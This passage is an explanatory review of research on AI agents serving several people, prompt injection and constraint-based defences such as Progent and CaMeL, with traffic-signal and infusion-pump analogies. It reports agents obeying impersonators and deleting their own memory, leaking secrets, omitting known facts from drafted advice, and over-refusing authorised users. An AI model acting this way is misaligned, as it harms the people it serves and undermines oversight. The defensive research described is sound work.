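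To find out how many of the errors came from having several people in the conversation, the researchers gave four models only the top-ranked person's request. GPT-4o-mini improved by 5.8 percentage points and Qwen3-30B by 11. GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7.1 points worse. Other people's requests therefore explain some of the two weaker models' errors, but not those of the other two.

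The evidence is clearer for meetings. In a variant of the task, a single organiser answered for all the participants, and success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63% to 94% when the participants' availability was known from the start. The calendars and limits were the same in both versions, so most of the difficulty lay in keeping track of who had said what. In one failure, Llama 3 70B wrote that everyone had agreed to meet at half past ten on Wednesday, after a participant had told it that time was impossible.

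These offices and their staff are synthetic, and another language model played the users in the second and third tasks. Replacing that model with a weaker one lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores. Developers have since released stronger models. Yang and colleagues stress that a fixed ranking by seniority is a convenience for testing, and that real authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent.

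The first task also limits a model to accepting or refusing an order, though a sensible assistant would sometimes ask a supervisor. *DiscernBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in institutions, adds that option. In one of its set-ups, separate agents assess whether a request falls within the institution's rules, whether it would cause hidden harm and whether someone else has to approve it. Another agent reads their assessments and cooperates, refuses or escalates.

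### A verified list of names in the prompt

If a model can't tell who is who, an obvious remedy is to tell it. Yang and colleagues added a list of authenticated identities, roles and authority levels to the prompt, together with an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. They also tried removing every lower-ranked request before the model saw it. The table gives the change in how accurately the models carried out conflicting orders, in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets:

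| Model | Verified list and procedure added | Lower-ranked requests removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | +7.3 (2.1 to 12.5) | −5.2 (−11.1 to 0.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.4 (−0.8 to 7.6) | No result reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 (−9.0 to 1.2) | +15.3 (10.7 to 19.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 (−9.7 to −1.8) | No result reported |

The list helped one model, hurt another and had no clear effect on the other two. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by verifying identities and passing the results to the model. But the original prompt already stated each person's authority level, so the experiment measured what a verified list and a procedure add to those labels, not whether identities are useful. A model also can't distinguish a verified list from an unverified one, because it receives the list as text like everything else.

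Removing the lower-ranked requests left no conflict to resolve. This helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal, but Qwen3-30B may have done worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the removed requests sometimes contained context the model needed for the remaining ones. For example, if only a nurse's overruled request mentions the patient's allergy, deleting it makes the doctor's order harder to carry out safely. The filter in this test also made no mistakes about rank, which a real one would.

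In another experiment, the prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and stated that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it relied partly on titles. Authority can work this way in practice, for example on a hospital ward at night, where the doctor in charge may be the most junior one in the conversation.

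### Secrets over ten rounds

A model may refuse an unauthorised request and grant it later. In the second of Yang and colleagues' tasks, which ran for up to ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97% to 82% by the fifth round and stayed there. In one conversation, it refused an outsider access to a vault and later gave out a secret session ID, but kept saying that vault access was forbidden.

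GPT-5.2 leaked nothing at any point in the conversations, but by the end it was failing at least one authorised person in 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed an authorised person in only 4% but leaked something in 36%. A hospital that looked only at privacy would choose GPT-5.2, and some of its doctors would then be unable to see their own patients' records. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with people besides their user, reports a similar trade-off. Methods that made an assistant better at protecting its user's private information and keeping to the user's stated positions also risked making it refuse too many legitimate requests.

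How well a model keeps a secret also depends on who else is in the conversation, but the effect differs between models. GPT-5.2 revealed the secret to the attacker in 32% of conversations when the two were alone, but never when authorised people also took part. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, fell three times as much when authorised people took part as when it was alone with the attacker. A model's behaviour in a group chat is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in a private one.

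### Advising and drafting

In professional work, a model has to consider professional standards as well as the instructions people type. A doctor and a hospital administrator may both want something that medical standards forbid. *To Whom Do Language Models Align?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested ten leading models on 7,136 legal and medical scenarios in which the demands of users, institutions and professional standards conflicted. For example, an administrator might tell an AI medical assistant to cut costs in a way that the evidence doesn't support.

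The models generally upheld professional standards when asked for advice, but often failed to when asked to draft a document with the same content. For instance, a model might advise a doctor against a drug and then write a letter recommending it. Whether a model put the user or the institution first also differed between medicine and law, and this pattern varied across model families.

In the most common failure, the models produced harmful text and left out facts they had stated correctly elsewhere. In one case, a model under pressure from an authority wrote in its reasoning that a drug had been withdrawn from the market. It then recommended the drug without mentioning the withdrawal, so an administrator who read only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

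The gap matters for agents because they spend most of their time carrying out tasks. A hospital that tests a model by asking whom it would obey, or what it would advise, is testing the kind of request models handle best. The study also concludes that published rankings of principals, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, are unlikely to make models behave reliably in such conflicts. That seems right for the models it tested, because rewording a request as a drafting task could change the result.

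### Agents that served strangers

Yang and colleagues tested models in fictional offices and told them the rules in advance. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email and chat accounts and control of their own virtual computers, then invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each agent's instructions identified its owner.

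The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine of them. Another refused to reveal a social security number that was in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent checked the account's permanent ID, which hadn't changed, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent accepted the name without checking the ID, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

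Discord correctly identified the account sending the messages throughout, but the agent relied on the display name and had no record of its earlier suspicions. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also handles email and other services may have no single ID to rely on.

The agents also got one case right for poor reasons. A researcher emailed two of them, falsely claiming to be their real owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the story. But they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled, and then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. If the story had been true, the real owner would have had no way to regain control.

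Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent representation of whom an agent serves, whom it is dealing with and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The researchers looked for examples of failure in early software and did not measure how often failures happen. They also recorded successes, including an agent that rejected more than 14 variations of a message that used fake administrator tags to claim special privileges.

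### Instructions planted in content

A hidden instruction in a referral letter is an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. The letter's writer isn't a user and has no rank in the conversation, but the attack works if the model follows the instruction anyway.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, including some against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

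These rates don't directly measure real-world risk. Unlike most real attackers, the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. They also varied in skill and spread their efforts unevenly. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 39%.

Robustness depended more on who had trained a model than on how capable it was. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness and scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and that link could easily have been due to chance. Newer models can still be much more robust than their predecessors. When the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The few attacks that had originally beaten Opus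 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so an attack that gets past a well-defended model probably exploits a weakness the models share.

### Whether the weakness can be removed

The usual defence is to train models to treat everything in a document as information, never as an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this can't fully work. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval isn't an instruction, but whether the agent should pay depends on whether it's true. An agent that disregards every such statement will also disregard real approvals.

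They support the argument with a simple proof. Suppose the head of department has approved one refund, and a fraudster has written an identical email to obtain another. Nothing that the agent can check distinguishes the two cases. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both:

- chance of paying the fraudster = *p*
- chance of refusing the genuine claim = 1 − *p*

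If *p* is 0.2, the agent pays 20% of such fraudulent claims and refuses 80% of such genuine ones. Training can change *p*, but the two error rates always add up to 100%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that such a pair of cases will always exist. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify. The proof applies to any decision that rests on an unverifiable claim, so it is less specific to language models than the paper's title suggests. A human clerk who had only the same email would face the same limit.

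Their experiments show that current models also fail when they have the information they need. In one experiment, an email assistant had no permission to send replies, and another model repeatedly rewrote incoming emails to make it seem that the assistant had permission. The assistant, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent a reply in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with fewer than 1% for the original emails. It often mistook a quotation that the sender had invented for something its own user had said. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Two prompt injection detectors did about as well as guessing at telling emails that falsely claimed permission from ones that didn't.

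Some failures happened without an attacker. In another experiment, a colleague's email contained two requests for an assistant. The user had authorised one but not the other, which was to send a message to somebody outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models stopped sending them. The models also did better after handling a few legitimate requests from the same sender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out 7% of requests that went beyond its permission, down from 30%, though GPT-5.4 still carried out about a quarter.

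Clear limits and better training can therefore prevent many of these mistakes, but neither is enough to distinguish the two refund emails. That requires evidence the fraudster can't copy, such as the department head's signature on the exact claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention solutions such as cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user, and consulting outside records, but note that each covers only some of the claims an attacker could make. If software outside the model checks the signature before any money moves, a more persuasive email won't help a forged approval pass.

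## How can a verified order become a limit that the optimiser cannot trade away?

A signature check can establish that an order is genuine, but the system still has to act on it. If engineers add the order to the objective as one more term, the system will disobey whenever the other terms favour disobeying by a larger amount. Engineers can instead use the order to limit which actions the system may choose from, before it compares how good they are.

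Besides testing models, Yang and colleagues write this arrangement as a formula. In the notation of the weighted sum, it is:

choose the action *a* that maximises *w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)*, provided that *a* is in *F*

The feasible set, *F*, contains the actions left after software has applied every constraint. In Yang and colleagues' version, an explicit policy determines the set. The policy excludes any action that serves one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority, and any action that reveals private information to someone without permission to see it. The optimiser uses the weights only to choose among the remaining actions, so doubling the taxi firm's weight might change which of them it chooses, but can't bring back an action that the policy has removed.

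### What an order removes, and for how long

The policy also has to specify how each kind of order limits the actions the optimiser can choose. A city might rule that while a verified emergency vehicle is approaching on one road, the controller may not start or extend a green light for a crossing road. An ambulance with a valid certificate would trigger only that constraint, so it couldn't change the objective or shorten the yellow light.

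Suppose road A has a green light when the junction verifies a request from an ambulance on road B at 08:30:05. The controller immediately removes "Extend A" from the feasible set. It shows a yellow light on A for four seconds, holds every road at red for two, and turns B green at 08:30:11. The ambulance crosses at 08:30:20, and the controller includes A's green again the next time it computes the feasible set.

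If the ambulance turns off before the junction, no message will report that it has passed, so the constraint needs an expiry time. If it expires after 60 seconds and updates come every ten seconds, one request can affect about six decisions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a language-model agent's delayed actions can also take effect after their approval has lapsed. Software therefore has to recompute the feasible set just before an action takes effect.

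### The price of ignoring an ambulance

Suppose that serving road A is worth 60 points, serving road B is worth 10, and a verified ambulance on B needs a green. An engineer could subtract a penalty from A's score for ignoring the ambulance, or could remove A from the feasible set:

| Treatment of the order | Score for A | Score for B | Next green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 60 | 10 | A |
| Penalty of 30 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 10 | A |
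| Penalty of 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 10 | B |
| Penalty of 60, after A's worth rises to 80 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 10 | A |
| Hard constraint, whatever A is worth | Removed | 10 | B |

A penalty works only while it is larger than the difference in worth between the two roads. That difference was 50 when the engineer chose a penalty of 60, and it became 70 when more cars arrived on A. If A could never be worth more than 100, any penalty above 100 would have the same effect as the hard constraint. But someone who doesn't know about the penalty can change the weights, for example to count pedestrians, and raise A's worth so much that the controller ignores ambulances.

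Penalties have a further weakness in systems that learn from rewards, because emergencies are rare and frequent ordinary rewards can outweigh an occasional penalty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for this reason, programs trained with a strong penalty for unsafe outcomes were still generally less safe than programs whose unsafe actions were blocked.

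Engineers can still apply a hard constraint to a learned controller. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a neural network chooses among eight pairs of green signals that don't conflict. Before each choice, software works out which pairs the signal's current state allows and gives the others a very large negative score, so the chance of choosing them is practically zero. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this technique, called action masking, to make a controller finish each minimum green, yellow light and all-red pause. A verified ambulance request could remove pairs in the same way, and the network wouldn't need to learn anything about ambulances.

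### When two ambulances meet

Now suppose a second verified ambulance is approaching on road A. Every action ignores one of the two ambulances, so a rule that removes all such actions leaves the controller with no feasible action. Dropping both orders would be no better, since the objective would then favour the ambulance on A by 60 to 10 only because more cars are waiting beside it.

The policy therefore needs an order of precedence. Delaware's rules for traffic signals recommend ranking requests by the importance of the vehicle or the difficulty of stopping it: trains first, then boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, trams and buses. *Traffic Signal Preemption*, from the Texas road agency TxDOT, also puts trains first. A train driver has no more legal authority over the junction than an ambulance driver does, but the train can't stop in time. Precedence among valid commands is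 therefore separate from the sender's seniority.

With a ranking, the controller can build the feasible set in steps. It starts with every physically safe action, then goes through the valid orders from highest rank to lowest, removing the actions that break each one. If applying an order would leave no actions, the controller sets that order aside and records that it did so. The optimiser then uses its objective to choose among the remaining actions.

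Delaware's list gives two ambulances the same priority because they belong to the same class. A city has to add a tie-break, such as which request came first or which patient the dispatcher considers more urgent. Before using one, it should check whether the ambulances will arrive far enough apart for both to pass without stopping. If the ambulance on B is 8 seconds away with a green already showing, and the one on A is 20 seconds away, the controller can let B's ambulance through and then take six seconds to change the signals. A gets its green after about 14 seconds, before its ambulance arrives, so neither has to stop.

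### Limits that hold on average

Decisions at a junction affect later decisions, since a queue that the controller ignores now will still be there in a minute. The standard mathematical framework for optimising a series of decisions under limits is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a situation by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit *d* on the total:

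maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

*R* is the total reward over an episode, such as a day of traffic, *C* is the total cost, and E means the average over many episodes. The reward might be the number of people who get through the junction, and the cost might be the number of seconds that ambulances wait at red lights.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let software adjust its size. This is the Lagrangian method, which maximises

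E[*R*] − λ × (E[*C*] − *d*)

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the multiplier λ rises while the system breaks the limit and falls while the system stays within it. Suppose the limit is 25 seconds of ambulance waiting a day, the current average is 40, and the software changes λ by a tenth of the difference. λ rises by 1.5. If the average then drops to 20, λ falls by 0.5, and the controller can give more weight to other road users. This fixes one fault of the fixed penalty, because λ keeps rising if traffic on A becomes more valuable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states that the method finds the true optimum under certain mathematical conditions.

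But an optimiser will use all the delay a limit allows if that improves its objective. If one ambulance comes each day and waits 100 seconds whenever the controller ignores it, a limit of 25 seconds on the average wait lets the controller ignore one ambulance in four. If ignoring ambulances moves more traffic, ignoring one in four is the best solution to the problem as the engineer wrote it. The survey notes that the best strategy may have to choose between actions at random to meet a limit exactly.

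Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, show that a system can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in some episodes. In their example, a system has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times that limit. They also tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the trained robots didn't meet the limit on average either. One algorithm did on the easiest task, with an average of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139 and it seldom reached the target.

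Stronger constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes, didn't help on the tasks with many hazards. The robots stopped earning rewards before they became safe. But in simulations of running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept performance high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control is possible where a system can often be safe and successful in the same episode. Their tasks are very different from traffic, but the distinction between an average and a worst case still applies. A limit on average waiting suits ordinary drivers, whose delays can balance out over a week, but not ambulances, because a fast journey on one day can't make up for a fatal delay on another.

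### Blocking each forbidden action

A shield checks every action before the system takes it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that builds one from a model of the environment. The software computes the risk of each action in each state and gives the learning program a list of the actions it may take at each step. The program never takes an unlisted action, even while learning. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) contrast shielding with Lagrangian methods, which often work well but don't provide proof that a system is safe at any given time.

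The proof is only as reliable as the model. Suppose a junction lies just beyond a railway crossing, so holding the light at red for another ten seconds could leave a car stuck on the tracks. The city accepts at most a 1% chance of this each time. Engineers have watched the controller extend the red light 200 times without a car stopping on the tracks. If they put the observed rate into the model, the risk is zero and the shield allows the action. But 200 safe results are compatible with a true risk of up to about 1.8%, using a 95% confidence interval. A shield that used the upper end of that interval would block the action until engineers had seen about 370 safe results in a row.

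Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields of both kinds for simulations that included versions of the game Pacman. With small or moderate amounts of data, shields that used the observed rates frequently missed the required level of safety, though the programs often scored well. Shields that allowed for the worst case within the confidence intervals met that level throughout. These shields were stricter at first and lowered the programs' scores, and with very little data the researchers sometimes couldn't build one. As the data grew, the scores approached those achieved with a shield based on the true probabilities.

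No amount of data helps if the model leaves out something that matters. If the engineers watched the crossing only in summer, the confidence interval doesn't account for ice. The masks on learned signal controllers avoid most of this difficulty, because a rule such as "finish the minimum green" depends only on how long the light has been green, which the controller knows exactly and doesn't have to predict.

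### The conflict monitor

Signal cabinets have long contained a device that works on the same principle, called a conflict monitor. It reads the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a list of greens that may be lit together. If two conflicting roads both have green for about half a second, it disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the junction flashing. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for all-red flashing in this case, which drivers treat as a stop sign on every road. The junction keeps flashing until a technician has fixed the problem, according to the *Knowledge Base* of Jefferson County, Colorado.

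The monitor is a strong limit because it is separate from the controller. An objective with the wrong weights, a badly trained network or a forged order can change what the controller requests, but the monitor still intervenes if the result is two conflicting greens. It also covers hardware faults. *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*, a patent, lists faulty switches and wrongly connected wires among the causes of improper signals. WSDOT, the road agency of Washington State, has a test procedure for the monitor that comes with each cabinet.

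The monitor enforces only a narrow limit. It can't give an ambulance a green, and all-red flashing slows the ambulance along with everyone else. It also checks the voltages on the signal wires rather than where the lights point. Jefferson County mentions that accidents and strong winds sometimes turn a signal head so that the wrong drivers see its green. The junction is then dangerous even though every voltage is correct. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring* extends the check a little by comparing the lights with the signal states that the junction broadcasts to connected cars.

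### Time for pedestrians to finish crossing

Pedestrian clearance time lets someone who has just stepped off the kerb reach the other side before traffic moves. *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), from the manual of California's road agency, Caltrans, recommends calculating it from a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, which gives 16 seconds for a road 56 feet wide. Where older or disabled people often cross, engineers should consider 2.8 feet per second, which gives 20 seconds. Engineers may adjust the speed, but once they have calculated the time, the signal must provide all of it, however many cars are waiting. At least the last two seconds must be a steady "don't walk" signal before conflicting traffic gets a green.

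Caltrans lets the signal shorten or omit the pedestrian's time while it changes over for an ambulance or another vehicle with the right to interrupt it. If somebody has just started across the 56-foot road and an ambulance is ten seconds away, the full clearance would delay the ambulance by at least six seconds. The exception allows the ambulance to get its green while the pedestrian is still in the road. NCUTCD, a US committee that drafts changes to traffic-signal rules, explained in a proposal some years ago that drivers of emergency vehicles are trained to watch for pedestrians who haven't finished crossing. The committee didn't think bus drivers qualified, and it decided to write down the conditions for cutting the time short instead of listing every vehicle that couldn't.

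The ambulance's order therefore removes A's green from the feasible set and allows a normally forbidden action, cutting short a pedestrian's crossing. The second change deserves a stricter check, because an impostor who could also cancel clearance times might get somebody killed, while one who could only remove greens would cause delay.

### Hard and soft limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and many have two limits for each drug. A hospital's pharmacists load a list of drugs and doses, called a drug library, onto the pumps. If a nurse enters a dose above the soft limit, the pump shows a warning, which the nurse can override. Above the hard limit, the pump won't start until the nurse enters a lower dose. Suppose a drug's soft limit is 10 milligrams an hour and its hard limit is 20. A nurse who types 80 instead of 8 has to correct it,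 but one who types 18 can override the warning.

Ohashi and colleagues reviewed the research on these pumps in 2014 and concluded that soft limits prevented fewer errors than hard ones because nurses overrode them so often. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors using prescribing software also overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since a patient may need an unusual dose and much of the software warns too often. For the same reasons, not every limit should be hard. But a soft limit is in effect a penalty of one extra button press, and a tired nurse will usually accept it.

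Hard limits can also fail when people can bypass them. In a 2005 trial with heart-surgery patients, Rothschild and colleagues found that such infusion pumps did not significantly reduce serious medication errors. Nurses had bypassed the drug library in about a quarter of infusions, so the pump had no limits to apply. The pumps were well engineered, but a constraint has to cover every way of performing the action, including the quick one that staff use when they are busy.

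### Checking every tool call

A language-model agent affects the world through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "order scan, patient 4471, chest, 9 March". Software can check these far more easily than the model's reasoning. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each call with a list of rules before the tool runs. It first applies the rules that forbid calls, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. A rule can set the same limits on patient, scan and date as Dr Lind's token did.

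Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A separate program uses formal logic, not a language model, to check whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any that add permissions need approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed it. An organisation can also place its own fixed rules above everyone else's, in order of authority. A hospital's ban on sending records outside the building would then hold regardless of any lower-ranked rules written by a vendor, a doctor or the model.

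Shi and colleagues treat removing permissions as safe. That is mostly true for an agent that sends email, because a blocked call leaves things as they were. It is less true for a traffic signal controller, because withholding a green light from a road keeps people waiting there.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent stayed about as good at its ordinary tasks. These figures are for a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. The initial rules alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attackers who studied Progent might succeed more often than the ready-made attacks in a benchmark.

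Checks can also help an agent that nobody is attacking. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline agent whose tools would carry out any correctly written request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of its failures, the agent left the records in the wrong state without an error message. The researchers added four short checks that read the airline's database before allowing a change. With these checks, GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap model, completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6%. In one task, the user tells a false story to get a refund that isn't due. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

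The check succeeded because it used the booking record, not the story. *NOMOS* (2026) applies the same principle to rules that software derives from an organisation's written policies. Its checks use only tool outputs and the user's statements, never the model's own claims. They run in microseconds without a language model.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, controls how an agent forms its plan as well as what it may do. Suppose Dr Lind asks an agent to find the recommended date in a referral letter and book patient 4471's scan for that day. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains the division of labour:

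1. One language model sees Dr Lind's request but not the letter. It writes a short program: get the date from the letter, then order a scan for patient 4471 on that date.
2. A second language model reads the letter and returns a date. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a label on each value that records where it came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values and their labels against a policy.

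If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the patient's records to a stranger, only the second model reads it. That model can't send email, and the program has no step for sending an email either. The instruction can still change the date, which is why the fourth step matters. A policy might require any date that comes from a letter to fall in March.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The design makes some loss unavoidable. For example, if Dr Lind says "do whatever the letter asks", the first model has to write a plan for a letter it hasn't seen.

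The policies in the fourth step can reduce the number of completed tasks much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. It also found ways for private information to get past CaMeL's labels. The paper's own system has a computer-checked proof that its labels track information correctly. An agent built on that system did about as well as CaMeL with its policies switched off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

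CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass tasks to other agents. One agent may correctly treat a sentence in a document as untrusted, then include it in a message to a second agent, which treats the whole message as an order from its user. The paper extends CaMeL to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. The researchers also built an attack that got past CaMeL on each agent. The extension made agents worse at ordinary tasks, by a modest amount for the strongest models and more for weaker ones. The researchers ran the tests without policies on tool calls, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose.

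For a hospital, that choice is probably the most important part. These designs can show that no letter has added a step to the plan, but not that the hospital has written the right rule about dates.

### Cases that the rules leave out

A check gives the same answer every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that the answer may be wrong. One of the airline checks was meant to stop mistakes about baggage, but 40 of the 42 changes it blocked were correct. The check on cancellations blocked 161 changes and was right every time. The same people wrote both checks as short pieces of code, and only a comparison with the correct answers revealed the difference. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on rules that people can easily get wrong or leave incomplete.

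*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines cases where nothing the model can see shows that an action is forbidden. For example, a patient may have asked the hospital not to show their records to a particular nurse, but the request may be stored in a system that the agent never opens. The paper proposes keeping a map of the organisation's people, documents and permissions, applying each proposed action to a copy of the map, and checking whether the result breaks a rule. The difficulty then is keeping the map complete. Other rules need judgement. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can decide from the current records, which excludes rules with conditions such as "unless clinically necessary".

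Checks on single actions also miss what an agent fails to do. A rule can block a scan for the wrong patient, but there is no action to block if the agent never asks whether the patient has a pacemaker. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a policy into a map of required steps and checks after each user message which ones remain. On simulated airline, shop and telecom tasks, the score for succeeding on all four attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.62. For telecom, where the procedures are longest and most fixed, it rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The checker is itself a language model, so it improves reliability but does not guarantee compliance. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can confirm before a plan runs that a required step will eventually happen.

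### Keeping to the letter

An optimiser looks for the best action that the rules permit, so it tends to find whatever the rules failed to forbid. The robots in Tetteh and Fleming's tests could score better on their objective by giving up on the task. Traffic controllers can all obey a rule to give an ambulance green lights and still leave it stuck, if the one at the next junction has filled the road ahead with cars.

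People do the same under pressure. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Because the clock started when patients came through the door, some hospitals left them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target (Bevan and Hood, 2006). An algorithm that assigned beds under the same constraint might do the same, without the embarrassment that can restrain people.

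Tighter rules help against each trick once somebody has found it. The city can require the controller to clear the road beyond the junction, and the hospital can start timing when the ambulance parks, but neither can list every trick in advance. Shi and colleagues concede that Progent can't stop an attacker from steering an agent towards one permitted option over another, such as the attacker's own product over others the user would accept.

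It is safer to state the constraint in terms closer to what the sender of the order wants, and to measure that outcome separately. For the ambulance, a rule about total delay between the station and the hospital is harder to satisfy without helping the ambulance than a rule about one green light. It is also harder to enforce, because the delay depends on drivers, weather and a dozen other junctions, while the controller can guarantee only the colour of its own light. A city can use both by making the green light a hard constraint at each junction and having somebody compare ambulance journey times every month. If nearly every request got a green light and the journeys are no faster, the constraint is the wrong one.

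## Can someone steer the system through its data without giving an order?

Suppose 12 cars are waiting on road A and 6 on road B, and the controller gives the next green to the longer queue. If one car on B reports itself as eight cars, the controller counts 13 there and gives B the green. Nobody has given an order, so the system has none to check. The controller is allowed to give either road the green, so no constraint blocks the choice and the conflict monitor detects nothing unusual.

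When a system bases its decisions on data, anyone who supplies the data has some control over those decisions, though narrower control than an order would give. The driver on B can't shorten the yellow light, and the lie works only because this controller counts cars. Every honest driver has a little of the same influence, since a controller that ignored cars would be useless. The influence becomes a problem when a report is false, or when one source has far more of it than its share of the traffic warrants.

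### One false car among a hundred

The best-known demonstration concerns I-SIG, a traffic signal controller that the US Department of Transportation sponsored. I-SIG uses the positions and speeds that connected cars broadcast by radio to estimate when each car will reach the stop line. It then counts the arrivals for each of eight traffic movements and looks for the sequence of green lights with the least total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%.

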